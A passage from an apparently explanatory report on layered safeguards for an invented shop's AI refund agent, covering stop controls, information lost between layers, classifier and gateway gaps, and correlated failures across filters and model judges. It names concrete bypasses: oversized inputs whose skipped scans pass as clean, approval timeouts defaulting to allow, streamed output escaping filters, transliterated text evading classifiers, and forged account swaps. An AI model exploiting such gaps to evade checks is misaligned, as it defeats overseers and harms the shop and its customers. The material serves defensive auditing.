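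A framework's developers could reply that they never promised to stop parallel work. Khan accepts that the behaviour may be deliberate and calls it a mismatch between what operators expect and what the software does. Whether it is a bug makes little difference to an audit, because the email is a separate effect and needs its own check.

Other stop controls had gaps too. When a person approved a request, LangGraph restarted the step from the beginning, so an action the agent had taken just before asking happened twice. Three other frameworks avoided this by saving completed work. In all six frameworks, at least one kind of tool could finish its action after the operator saw that the run was cancelled.

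Khan's remedy is a separate program, SoundGate, that must release each action before it happens. With SoundGate in place, none of the 1,200 runs leaked. This result also depends on complete mediation, meaning that every action has to go through the gate.

### The same model through a different entrance

Safeguards can also depend on how a request reaches the model. Many providers offer both a consumer app and an API, which developers use to connect their own software to the model. The two may have different filters, instructions and tools, even when they use the same model.

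This became an issue before the US midterm elections in November 2026. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reported a test of seven AI platforms for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were outdated or wrong on a stated fact. The rate was one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

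According to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (November 2026), Anthropic responded to a nonprofit's test by saying that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit replied that it had found similar results on the web interface.

Anthropic's explanation is plausible, because providers have treated chatbots and APIs differently before. Proof News' *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises* reported that, during the 2024 election, Anthropic said its election safeguards would reach the chatbot first and that it hoped to improve the API later. Proof News also found that Meta's and Google's consumer apps gave safe stock answers where their APIs had given inaccurate ones. Settings also affect the answers. Anthropic says that Claude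 can find current election information when web search is on, but otherwise has only its training data, which may be out of date.

The testers' reply still weakens the explanation considerably, because if the web interface did about as badly, missing safeguards on the API can't account for most of the errors. Asking the same questions through both interfaces on the same day, with the search settings recorded, would help settle the question.

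The API results may be more relevant to businesses. Fortune (2024) reported that a Meta spokesman called an earlier set of election findings "meaningless" because they did not mirror what people typically experience with a chatbot. But the refund agent's customers reach the model through the shop's API connection, so evidence from the consumer app may not apply to them. For example, the usage figures in Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) describe conversations on Claude.ai, so they are little use for understanding traffic from a shop's agent.

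Even an intermediary that only relays requests can change test results. Khan found that Llama 3.3 70B almost never wrote the risky combination of calls through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, but did so 8% of the time through a direct connection to a company hosting the same model. Through OpenRouter, the model did not combine even harmless calls, so the low rate was not evidence of caution. The shop should therefore test its agent through the same gateway, account type and settings that its customers' requests will use.

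### The refund agent's routes

The table applies the procedure to the invented shop. It covers only the shop's refund check and the bank's fraud check, because the other layers check text, not whether a payment is due.

| Route to the customer | Shop's refund check | Bank's fraud check | Independent record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund call up to €200 | Checked | Checked | Bank statement compared with orders |
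| Refund above €200, after staff approval | Checked, if the payment waits for the decision | Checked | Time of payment compared with time of approval |
| Overnight job that resends failed payments | Bypassed | Checked | Bank statement, searched for duplicates |
| Email asking the accounts clerk to pay | Conditional: depends on what the clerk looks up | Checked | Bank statement compared with orders |
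| Direct connection from the agent's server to the bank | Prevented by a network rule | Not reached | Firewall log and bank statement |
| Tool that issues store vouchers | Bypassed | Bypassed | Vouchers redeemed, in the shop's accounts |

The voucher tool is the route that no layer checks. Its call passes through the gateway and the provider's filters, but a polite message with a €150 voucher contains nothing that either is set up to detect. The shop also has to decide whether a voucher counts as a refund under its claim and, if not, list vouchers as an exclusion.

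The overnight job is a less obvious case because the bank does check its payments. But if the bank's first confirmation got lost, the job may pay a refund twice, and the bank has no order record to show the mistake. The simplest fix is to give the bank credentials to one small program, a reference monitor for the shop's money, that runs the shop's refund checks just before each payment. The refund tool, the overnight job and the clerk would all have to use it, and the voucher tool could use the same checks. Listing routes does not reveal every fault, since a request can also change between two layers that both check it.

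A route marked "prevented" needs a test, because a network rule may be documented but missing from the server. The tester tries the forbidden action from the agent's own server, with the agent's permissions and a harmless payload, such as a one-cent transfer to another of the shop's accounts. The attempt should fail, and the bank statement should show no payment. The permitted route should still work at the same time, because a general outage would also make the attempt fail. The tester should also repeat the attempt in a test environment with the rule switched off. If it fails there too, the test doesn't show whether the rule works.

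Khan tested SoundGate's surroundings in this way, using a stand-in for a tool that a developer had forgotten to connect to the gate. The stand-in tried to write a file, open a local connection and create shared memory. The restrictions blocked all three attempts, which had succeeded without them, but still let a request to the gate through.

Khan also compares ways to ensure that actions use the gate. If the shop relies on developers to connect each tool, a forgotten one will act unchecked and nobody will notice. A program that scans the code can find some of these omissions, but not those hidden in other companies' software. A kernel rule that allows network connections only to the gate is stronger, because a forgotten tool fails with an error the first time it tries to connect elsewhere. That rule doesn't cover files and shared memory, which need separate rules.

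The shop has to repeat the audit whenever someone adds a tool, a scheduled job or a bank credential. The marketing team could easily have added the voucher tool months after the engineers finished testing the refund limit.

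## Losses of information between one layer and the next

Even if every route to a payment has a check, the layers may not be checking the same request. The model turns a conversation into a tool call, and the shop's code turns that call into a payment instruction. One layer can therefore correctly approve an early version of the request while a later version causes harm.

In *CONTINUITY*, Zheng and Yang (2026) call this failure security-context discontinuity. It occurs when a fact that justified an action disappears, changes or goes out of date before the action takes effect.

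### A wrong account with valid signatures

In the main example, a policy gateway approves a transfer of 5,000 to "merchant 9" based on a verified invoice. "Merchant 9" is an alias for a bank account. The payment needs the real account, so an adapter, a program that translates requests from one format to another, looks up the alias and replaces it. A faulty or compromised adapter puts in the attacker's account instead.

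The later checks all pass. The adapter's cryptographic signature is valid because the adapter did issue the message and nobody has altered it since. A list of permitted tools allows the payment because the tool is still "transfer". Some systems also issue a permit that specifies the exact payment, including the account, to prevent any later change. But if the system issues the permit after the adapter has finished, the permit authorizes a payment to the attacker.

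Comparing the final version with the original would have caught the M.I.T. gateway's swapped bytes. Here it would reject every payment, even legitimate ones, because an alias and an account number should differ.

Zheng and Yang therefore ask for evidence that the change was correct. A trusted directory signs a statement that "merchant 9" stands for a particular account, valid for this task until a set time. A separate verifier then checks that the alias matches the one the gateway approved and that the account matches the one in the final instruction. A compromised adapter can't forge the directory's signature, but the verifier will still accept a wrong account if somebody has entered it in the directory.

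The refund agent could make this mistake even if no attacker has compromised its software. Suppose the shop's code approves a refund "to the original payment method" and a payment library looks up the account. If the library reads the customer's current profile instead of the order, a customer who has just changed the saved account will receive the money in the new one. Under the shop's claim, that refund is wrongful, although each program did what its programmers intended.

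### Four kinds of loss

Zheng and Yang distinguish four ways information can be lost between layers. One is omission, where a layer leaves out a field that a later decision depends on. They prove that if two requests differ only in the missing field, the next layer has to treat them alike because it receives identical data, so it will be wrong about one of them unless it can recover the field from a trustworthy source. For example, one €60 refund might go to the account in the order record and another to an account that the customer typed into the chat. If the approval step receives only the amount, it has to pass both or stop both, and will be wrong about one of them either way.

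Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building agents, can ask an outside service to approve each tool call without giving it all the information the agent has. Microsoft requires the request to contain the user's message and the tool's inputs, but the chat history, earlier tool results and the agent's reason for choosing the tool are optional. The service may also ignore some of what it receives. According to CrowdStrike's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Collector*, the security firm's checking service, AIDR, receives the recent conversation but analyses only the tool's name and inputs.

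Authority can also grow as information passes between layers. A customer writes that a manager has already agreed to the refund, a summarising step shortens this to "refund approved", and the next program treats that as permission. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents*, calls this authority laundering and gives the example of an error log. The log may be good evidence of which file failed, but nobody should accept it as approval for a change, since an attacker may be able to write in it. Under Zheng and Yang's rule, an ordinary step may keep or reduce authority, and only a separately signed grant can add any. If every step follows this rule, a customer's message cannot become permission, however often it is summarised or translated.

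The third kind of loss is reuse, in which a program applies an approval for one thing to another. When staff approve €340 for the armchair, that approval doesn't cover €340 for a different order. If the approval names the order and amount but not the receiving account, an attacker who controls a program in between can change the account and the approval will still match. Limiting a value to a safe range doesn't prevent reuse. In Zheng and Yang's payment setting, an outside document may supply an amount of up to 20,000 cents, but the approval also contains a fingerprint of the exact amount so that it can't be used for any other amount in the range. Santos-Grueiro likewise ties each approved value to one field, so that permission to use a file path as the file to edit can't serve as permission to run a command.

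Finally, an approval can become outdated. Suppose a member of staff approves the armchair refund on Friday, and on Saturday the customer's card company reverses the original payment. If the shop pays on Monday because of Friday's approval, the customer gets the money twice. Continuity, the prototype that Zheng and Yang built, rechecks the current policy and whether any approvals have been withdrawn immediately before an action takes effect. Each permit carries a number that works only once, but a program could still request a second permit for the same refund, so the permit also includes a key that identifies the task. When a second request arrives with the same key, the system returns the first result and doesn't pay again.

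### What the CONTINUITY tests measured

Zheng and Yang, the co-founders of ZAST.AI, defined 32 classes of fault, such as a dropped source label, an expired approval or a tool swapped for another. They tested each class in office email, payments, software deployment and delegation between agents, with 20 variations per setting, for a total of 2,560 attack instances. The tests used no language model and started with the harmful action already proposed, so a model's chance refusal could not improve the results.

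They ran the attacks against Continuity and six simpler sets of checks. "Provenance" in the table means a record of where each value came from.

| Set of checks | Combinations stopped, out of 128 | Attack instances that caused harm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100% |
| List of permitted tools | 0 | 100% |
| Policy gateway | 4 | 96.9% |
| Policy gateway with provenance | 20 | 84.4% |
| Permit for the exact final action | 24 | 81.3% |
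| Gateway and permit together | 44 | 65.6% |
| Continuity | 128 | 0% |

The best incomplete set stopped 44 combinations, the sum of the 20 and 24 above it, which suggests that a gateway and a permit catch quite different faults. Zheng and Yang attribute the remaining harm to the unchecked step between them, since the permit accepts whatever the adapter produces without comparing it with what the gateway approved.

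Continuity also completed all 700 legitimate tasks. Each included a genuine alias lookup, so the system was not simply forbidding every change. In another 200 tasks, a value came from an outside source without the required approval, and the system held all of them for further confirmation. When the researchers removed one check at a time, most removals reopened between 4 and 24 combinations. Removing the rule against growing authority reopened none, because other checks caught the same faults.

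These results show that the prototype handles the faults its designers thought of. Zheng and Yang wrote both the defense and the attacks, and they warn against reading zero harm in 2,560 instances as an estimate of how often real attacks would succeed. The 65.6% doesn't estimate that either. The 20 variations of each combination change names and amounts but follow one design, so the figure amounts to 84 failures in 128 combinations. A permit handles replayed payments well, so the figure would have been lower if the suite had included more of them. Zheng and Yang also built the six simpler sets themselves rather than testing commercial products.

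A real deployment would be harder. The prototype keeps its simulated payments in memory and supports only one kind of legitimate change, the alias lookup, while real systems also convert currencies and translate between data formats. Speed is a smaller concern, as the prototype typically needed about 7 milliseconds per action, without network delays. The shop's greater obstacle is getting all the parties to agree on a format and on whose signatures count. It can set these rules in its own code, but it can't make the bank read a signed history of each refund, so its chain of evidence would end at the payment program.

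Santos-Grueiro tested a related design with live models. In 400 coding tasks, no unauthorised field, effect or call got through, and the agent completed 231 tasks safely. Not all the unfinished tasks can be attributed to the strict checks, since models also fail for other reasons. Even so, a company should measure completed work as well as blocked attacks.

### One filter for questions and another for answers

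Text filters lose information when each reads only part of a conversation. Suppose someone asks the shop's agent, "Is the customer at 12 Mill Lane away this week?" and the agent, which can look up paused deliveries, replies, "Yes, until Friday." A filter that reads only answers would find nothing wrong with the reply, and one that reads only questions might pass the question because the agent ought to decline it. Anyone who reads both can recognise that the agent has disclosed a customer's absence.

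Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers guard its models against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In one version, one classifier read the input and another read only the output. Anthropic concluded that this separation contributed to the system's vulnerability to jailbreaks, because some jailbreaks linked the input and output in ways that neither classifier could detect alone.

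*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the pair of classifiers with an "exchange" classifier. It checks the prompt first, then checks each new piece of the answer as the model writes it, together with the prompt and the answer so far. Testers tried to find a method that would get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions. The researchers counted a method as a high-risk vulnerability if, for more than five of the questions, it got answers at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

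Testers found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts on the old system (0.0187 per thousand) and 2 in 226,000 on the new one (0.0089 per thousand). The rate fell by about half, but luck could explain the difference, since testers would have found only about four in that many attempts at the old rate. Later results make the improvement more convincing. Cunningham and colleagues tested two further systems that also read input and output together, and testers found 5 vulnerabilities in 569,000 attempts on one and 1 in 198,000 on the other. Testers therefore found 8 vulnerabilities across the three systems that read input and output together, compared with about 19 expected at the old rate.

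Reading the texts together may not explain all of the improvement. The exchange classifier used a larger model to read outputs than the old system did, which increased compute use by 50%. The old and new systems also guarded different Claude models, though the researchers doubt that this mattered much. They changed the classifiers for the later systems, and for at least one of those systems they also revised the questions and the testers' rewards.

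The final version avoided the extra computing. A very lightweight check on the model's internal activity screens every exchange and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. The safeguard needs 3.5% as much computing as the old pair. It refused 0.05% of real traffic, whereas the first version, in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), had raised refusals by 0.38%. But most of that drop came before the joint reading, since the rebuilt version of the old pair already refused only 0.073%.

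A company can use this method only at a layer that has both the question and the answer. The model provider has both, and a gateway may too, depending on its settings. According to Kong's *AI AWS Guardrails Policy*, the gateway policy checks only input by default, and a setting determines whether it checks the whole exchange or just the user's words. If a company has the gateway check inputs and the provider check outputs, the two together cover the whole conversation, but neither checks a question together with its answer.

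### Mismatches in ordinary operation

Providers' and gateways' manuals describe other losses that require no clever attack, such as those caused by long inputs. Google Cloud limits the prompt-injection filter in Model Armor, its scanning service, to 10,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process). If a longer text produces no match, the filter returns "EXECUTION_SKIPPED" instead of "NO_MATCH_FOUND". This improves on the behavior described in an older version of the manual, in which the limit was 2,000 tokens and accuracy would fall beyond it without any error message.

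The new result helps only if the next program acts on it. TrueFoundry, whose gateway can use Model Armor, lists "MATCH_FOUND" as the result that blocks a request. A program that blocked requests only on that result would treat a skipped scan as a clean one, so a customer could get past the scan by pasting in a very long email thread.

Developers usually split text that is too long for a classifier to read at once. Meta's Prompt Guard reads 512 tokens at a time, and Meta advises developers to divide longer prompts and scan every part. Splitting can separate an instruction from the sentence that makes it harmful, much as separate input and output filters do. Overlapping the parts helps when the two sentences are close together, but not when they are pages apart.

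Streaming causes a different mismatch. Many applications display an answer piece by piece as the model writes it, so the customer may read the beginning before a filter has checked the whole. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes two modes. By default, the guardrail holds each piece until it has scanned it. In asynchronous mode, it sends pieces immediately and scans them in the background, so it can only block what comes after the harmful part. On one of its interfaces, Cloudflare's gateway evaluates a streamed response and logs the result, but the customer still receives the full text. TrueFoundry's gateway does not apply its output guardrails to streamed responses.

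Tool calls need stricter treatment than chat replies, and some products provide it. Cisco's gateway checks streamed text against simple pattern rules as it arrives, but when set to block, it holds tool calls until the stream ends. Input checks can also finish too late. TrueFoundry's gateway starts the model while some input checks are still running and cancels the request if one fails. A late cancellation does little harm if the model is only producing text, but if the provider runs tools on its own side, the model may have used one before the cancellation arrives.

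A tool call can also go ahead because the checker is too slow. In Copilot Studio, the outside service has one second to approve a call, and Microsoft's guide for developers warns that the agent treats a late answer as "allow". Microsoft's preview instructions for administrators describe a setting that blocks the query instead, but the default is "allow". The same instructions also say that the agent goes ahead if no decision arrives within a second, and they make no exception for the stricter setting. According to CrowdStrike, the chosen setting does apply to timeouts. A company that relies on the stricter setting should delay the checker by two seconds in a test environment and see whether the tool runs.

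A layer may also detect a problem and raise a flag that no later layer acts on. Cloudflare's guardrails can either block content or flag it, which means logging it for review. If nobody reads the log, flagging changes nothing. CrowdStrike documents a less obvious case. Its service can redact text, such as a card number in an email, but Copilot Studio's interface accepts only "allow" or "block" for the whole tool call. The redaction rule therefore switches to report-only, and the email goes out with the card number in it.

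Even a customer's settings can fail to carry over from one layer to the next. According to Microsoft, a guardrail that a customer assigns to an agent on its Foundry platform fully overrides the guardrail on the underlying model. If a customer sets a strict rule on the model and a looser one on the agent, only the looser rule applies, though the customer might expect the agent to obey both.

### A check for each handover

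The shop can look for these losses by taking each point where one program or organisation passes a request to another. For each, it writes down what must arrive unchanged, what may change and on what proof, and what the receiving side does if something is missing. For the invented refund agent, the list might look like this:

| Handover | Must arrive unchanged | May change, and on what proof | If something is missing |
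|---|---|---|---|
| Shop to text filters | The whole text, with the customer's words marked as such | The gateway may split long text if it gets a result for every part | Treat the text as unscanned and hold any refund that results from it |
| Text filters to shop | Each filter's result: passed, blocked, flagged, skipped or no answer | Nothing | Treat the result as "no answer", never as "passed" |
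| Model to refund code | Order number and amount | Nothing | Reject the call and have the model write a new one |
| Refund code to staff and back | Order, amount and account, as staff saw them | Staff may lower the amount under their own login | Ask staff again |
| Refund code to bank | Amount and one reference number per refund | "Original payment method" may become an account number if the order's payment record contains that account | Hold the refund and ask the bank whether it has already paid |

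Zheng and Yang distinguish two responses to a failed check. Continuity rejects a request outright if the evidence is false, as with an invalid signature or a withdrawn approval. If a value only lacks the approval it needs, the system asks for more evidence, because the request may be legitimate. The refund agent needs the same distinction, or it will turn away customers just because they wrote a long message.

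The shop should break each handover on purpose in a test environment, because a written list doesn't prove that the programs follow it. A tester can delete a field, add the word "approved" to the customer's message, attach the armchair's approval to another order and resend yesterday's payment instruction. To test the filters, the tester can end a long message with a harmless phrase that should be blocked, then repeat the test with streaming on. In each case, the tester should judge the result by whether the test bank account shows a payment, since a warning in a log may be another flag that nobody acts on.

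Some handovers are avoidable. If the refund code takes the account from the order's payment record and ignores any account in the tool call, neither the customer nor the model can change it on the way. The code still needs the right order number and a correct payment record, but the shop has one fewer field to protect across four organisations.

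## Calculating what several layers are worth together

Once the shop knows which layers check a refund, and that they all check the same request, it can estimate how many attacks get past all of them. The usual method is to multiply the layers' miss rates. Suppose tests show that the model's refusals and the provider's filters, counted as one layer, miss 10% of attempts to get a wrongful refund, the gateway misses 10%, the shop's refund check 5% and the bank's fraud check 20%. The product is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.0001, or 0.01%. With 400 attempts a quarter, the shop would pay a wrongful refund about once every six years. These figures, like all the shop's numbers, are illustrative.

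Multiplying is correct only if the layers miss attacks independently, so that a miss by one layer makes a miss by the others no more or less likely. We can't tell from the four miss rates whether this is true. But the joint miss rate is at most 5%, or 500 times the product, because any attempt that gets past all four layers must be among the 5% that the shop's check misses. It reaches 5% if the other three layers also miss everything the shop's check misses.

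Even a much smaller overlap makes the estimate far too low. Suppose 2% of attempts avoid all four layers and the original miss rates hold for the remaining 98%. The joint miss rate is then 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0001, or about 2.01%. The voucher tool, which no layer checks, could cause such an overlap if the shop counts vouchers as refunds.

| How the misses overlap | Joint miss rate | Wrongful refunds in 400 attempts |
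|---|---|---|
| At least one layer catches every attempt | 0% | 0 |
| The layers miss independently | 0.01% | 0.04 |
| 2% of attempts avoid all four layers, and the rest behave independently | 2.01% | 8 |
| The other layers miss everything that the shop's check misses | 5% | 20 |

The shop's claim allows four wrongful refunds, so given the same test results, the claim could be easily true or wrong by a factor of five. In the 2% case, better filters would hardly help. If the gateway cut its miss rate on the other attempts from 10% to 1%, the joint rate would fall only from 2.010% to 2.001%.

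### Bounds and correlation

The minimum of 0% in the table also follows from the miss rates. The layers together can catch at most the sum of what each catches alone. If that sum is below 100%, some attacks must get through. For n layers, the joint miss rate is at least p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ − (n − 1), or zero if this number is negative. It is negative for the shop's layers, so their minimum is 0%. But two layers that each miss 60% of attacks must jointly miss at least 20%, even if they never catch the same attack.

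For two layers, a single extra number locates the joint miss rate between the bounds. Give each attack a score of 1 for a layer that misses it and 0 for a layer that catches it. Multiplying an attack's two scores gives 1 only if both layers miss it, so the average of these products is the joint miss rate. In statistics, the average of a product equals the product of the averages, here p₁p₂, plus the covariance, which measures how far the two scores rise and fall together. The covariance is the correlation r times the two standard deviations, and a score that equals 1 with frequency p has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). This gives:

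> joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If both layers miss 10% of attacks, the first term is 1% and the square root is 9%, so a correlation of 0.1 raises the joint miss rate from 1% to 1.9%. The relative increase is larger for better layers. If both miss 1%, the product is 0.01%, and the same correlation raises the joint miss rate to about 0.11%, roughly eleven times as high.

A moderate correlation r between two layers' misses can also mean that one layer adds no protection. When the layers have different miss rates, r cannot reach 1, because the weaker layer misses some attacks that the stronger one catches. If the shop's check misses 5% of attacks and the bank's misses 20%, the highest possible r is about 0.46. At that value the bank misses everything the shop misses, so it adds no protection.

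Correlations between pairs of layers are not enough to extend the formula to three or more layers. Suppose three layers each miss half of all attacks, and no two are correlated. If the three were fully independent, they would all miss the same attack 12.5% of the time, but the true rate could be anywhere from 0% to 25%. To find it, someone has to count the attacks that all the layers miss.

### Common causes

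Engineers who build safety equipment have long dealt with this problem. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, divide a common cause into a root cause and a coupling factor, the shared property that exposes several components to the root cause. For example, if two pressure sensors share a pipe connection and solids plug it, both sensors fail, however reliable each is.

AI filters can share this kind of connection too. The gateway described earlier sends text to Microsoft's classifiers, so a company that also gets its model from Microsoft might run much the same classifier twice and count it as two layers. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) add in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* that filters can fail together because they come from the same model family or because neither can process the customer's language. A message in Telugu written with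 Latin letters may get past both the input and output filters.

The most common way to put a number on common causes is the beta factor, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. Beta (β) is the fraction of a component's failures that come from a common cause, and the model assumes that a common cause disables every parallel component at once. The original formulas concern equipment that fails between inspections. Carried over to two layers with the same miss rate p, the idea becomes:

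> joint miss rate = ((1 − β)p)² + βp

With p and β both at 10%, the two layers together miss 1.81% of attacks, and the common cause accounts for 1 percentage point of that. A third layer of the same quality lowers the total to 1.07%, and a fourth lowers it to 1.01%. Adding more layers can't bring it below 1%, because the common cause gets past all of them.

Choosing β is hard. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety equipment, has a checklist of 37 questions whose scores lead to values between 0.5% and 10%. Rausand and Lundteigen report criticism that the scores seem somewhat arbitrary and are not explained. The questions cover topics such as physical separation, staff training and environmental control, so a value from the checklist would be of little use for two text classifiers. The method is still used for physical plant, and *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), a handbook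 from the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, includes it among its models for common causes.

Engineers in the process industry often use layers-of-protection analysis, in which they multiply the frequency of an initiating event by each layer's probability of failure, just as the shop multiplied 400 attempts by 0.01%. *SIL Allocation for Mitigation Safety Functions* (Jahanian, 2025) explains that this method requires the layers to be independent of each other and of the initiating event. Engineers who can't ignore the dependencies should instead use a fault tree, a diagram that shows which combinations of basic failures lead to the accident.

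Independence from the initiating event is easy to overlook. Suppose a faulty data import makes a refunded order look as if it had never been refunded. The agent proposes a second refund, and the refund check approves it because it reads the same record, so the error that created the danger also disables the layer meant to stop it. Similarly, an attacker's message both starts the attack and is the text that the model and the filters have to judge.

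Designers of AI defenses don't always apply this condition. *CivicShield* (Patil, 2026) proposes seven layers for government chatbots and justifies them by multiplying their failure rates. Patil calculates that layering can cut successful attacks by a factor of ten to a hundred compared with a single layer, even with some correlation between failures. In a simulation, four of the seven layers together still missed 27.1% of the adversarial scenarios. The simulation didn't test the full design, but it shows that a working stack can fail much more often than the product of its layers' theoretical failure rates.

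### Why separate teams make the same mistakes

Layers from different companies may not fail independently, even if nobody copied anybody else. Software engineers once hoped for such independence from N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the computer follows the majority. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested that hope in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million more and compared the answers with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

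Six of the versions never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more versions failed together in 1,255 tests. The published statistics imply that if the versions had failed independently, this would have happened in about 126 tests. Eight versions failed at once in two tests.

The programmers had made similar mistakes in reasoning. For example, the program had to determine whether three points lie on a straight line. One way is to measure the angle at one of the points, which is 0 or 180 degrees when the points are in line, but more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. The same faults appeared in programs from both universities, so a shared teacher can't explain them.

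Knight and Leveson warned that their result might not hold for other programs and did not make N-version programming useless, but it did mean that engineers could not take the promised reliability for granted. Engineers cannot always check it by testing, either. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the extremely low failure rates life-critical software needs.

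Layers can fail together even without shared mistakes, because some cases are harder than others. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) credits Eckhardt and Lee with showing in 1985 that independently developed software versions still fail together more often than independence predicts. Suppose two filters each miss 5% of easy attacks and 55% of hard ones, and one attack in ten is hard. Each filter misses 10% of attacks overall, so multiplying the two rates suggests that both will miss 1%. But even if the filters behave independently within each group, they both miss 0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.55², or 3.25%, almost all of it from hard attacks.

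In general, the joint miss rate of two such filters is the product of their individual miss rates plus the variance of difficulty across inputs. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* cautions that these quantities are hard to estimate, so the model is mainly useful for explaining why joint failures happen.

Littlewood and Miller extended the model to versions built by different methods, since different cases may be hard for each. In theory, such versions can fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. Suppose that a tenth of attacks are hard for the first filter only, another tenth are hard for the second only, and the rest are easy for both. Each filter still misses 10%, but together they miss only 0.75%, compared with 1% if their failures were independent. This suggests choosing layers that work differently. Using a different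 supplier helps only if different attacks are hard for its product.

### One rule layer and four model judges

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested whether this holds for AI agents, using 1,119 labelled actions that an agent might propose, such as shell commands. The right response was to block 560 of them, allow 379 and warn about 180. The paper counted joint misses only on the 560 actions that should be blocked.

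The rule layer consisted of 174 text patterns that flag dangerous commands. The other four layers were language models acting as judges: OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. Each judge labeled the proposed action "allow", "warn", "block" or "review", where "review" passes the decision to a person. Every layer judged every action, so Yang could count the joint misses directly.

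| Pair | Missed alone | Joint misses if independent | Joint misses measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule layer and Opus | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 of 560) |
| Haiku and Opus | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 of 560) |

Multiplying miss rates worked for the rule layer and the judge but was wrong by a factor of almost five for the two judges, because they tended to miss the same cases. Haiku missed only 10.5% of all cases but 49% of the cases that Opus missed (29 of 59). The rule layer missed 12% of those cases (7 of 59), which is close to its usual rate. Multiplying always gives the right answer if each layer's miss rate is measured on the cases that got past the earlier layers (here 10.5% × 49% = 5.2%). The usual calculation goes wrong because it uses each layer's miss rate on all cases.

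The two judges' misses have a correlation of about 0.43. The beta-factor formula gives the same result only with a β of about 46%, far above the engineering checklist's maximum of 10%.

Yang also expresses the result as a number of equivalent independent layers. This is how many independent layers, each with the stack's typical miss rate, would give the joint miss rate that the experiment measured:

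> equivalent layers = ln(joint miss rate) ÷ ln(g)

ln is the natural logarithm, and g is the geometric mean of the layers' miss rates, which for two layers is the square root of their product. Haiku and Opus each miss 10.5%, so g is also 10.5%. Together they are worth ln(0.0518) ÷ ln(0.1054) = −2.96 ÷ −2.25 = 1.32 independent layers, so the second judge adds about a third of a layer. The rule layer and Opus together are worth 2.06.

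The scale's minimum can be above 1. If two layers miss 5% and 20%, g is 10%, and total overlap gives ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.1) = 1.30. Yang therefore reports the minimum next to each result. For Haiku and Opus it is 1.00, so their result of 1.32 reflects some extra protection.

Across all the pairs, two judges were worth between 1.2 and 1.6 layers, and the rule layer with one judge was worth between 1.8 and 2.1. Using judges from different companies helped little. Yang later added a judge from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and its misses overlapped with those of the American models about as much as theirs did with each other. It is unclear how much of the overlap comes from difficult cases rather than something the models have in common. Yang's estimates of the share due to difficulty range from 32% to 62%, depending on how one measures difficulty and counts misses.

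The experiment has limits. Yang also developed the rule layer, and the test cases came from the same project, which had used some of them to tune the rules. No attacker adapted to the defenses, and a formal attempt to prove that the rules and judges were independent failed. On a collection of 558 risky scripts from another team, the rule layer's results were only about halfway between total overlap and independence. The rule layer missed 431 of those scripts and the best judge missed 336. By the lower bound above, both must have missed at least 209 of the same scripts, more than a third of the collection.

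The gap between the two kinds of pair is still convincing because it appeared again when Yang repeated the tests with other versions of the Claude models, even though individual miss rates changed a lot. One judge's misses fell from 95 to 21 with an earlier version of the model.

### Better layers that add nothing

Suppliers usually advertise how well a filter performs alone, but Yang's data show that this can be a poor guide to what it adds to other layers. An extra set of rules for cloud services cut the rule layer's miss rate from 13.4% to 10.0%. But when Yang combined the rule layer with each possible trio of judges, the extra rules stopped no additional actions in any stack, because the judges already caught everything the new rules caught.

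A cruder list of 50 forbidden patterns missed 85.7% of the harmful actions, but it caught a few that the trios of judges had let through, under the stricter of Yang's two ways of counting misses. A shop choosing between the two products by score would pick the other one, which caught nothing its judges had missed.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, draw a similar conclusion about methods for making AI models themselves safe. Ten methods that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together once in ten billion times if their failures were independent, but 10% of the time if they were perfectly correlated. Dung and Mai therefore argue that researchers should often prefer a method with unusual weaknesses to a more reliable one that fails in the same conditions as the rest.

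Two independent layers can still miss more harmful actions than two overlapping ones. On the part of Yang's collection that dealt with cloud services and similar systems, the standard rule layer missed 52.9% of harmful actions because its rules were not written for those systems. If a layer like that were independent of a judge that misses 10.5%, the two together would miss about 5.6%, slightly more than the two overlapping judges did. The count of equivalent layers would be 2, but the shop would be no safer than with a count of 1.32. The count shows only how much the misses overlap, so the shop still needs the joint miss rate to know how many attacks succeed.

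Averages can hide the same weakness. Darapaneni and colleagues give an illustrative calculation for an insurer's chatbot in which the model and its two text filters stop most direct attempts to override its instructions, but none of the requests for documents that the user has no right to see. Only a check on access rights can catch those requests. The shop should therefore calculate a joint miss rate for each kind of wrongful refund, because a good average might hide the fact that every layer misses duplicates.

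### Whether "review" counts as a catch

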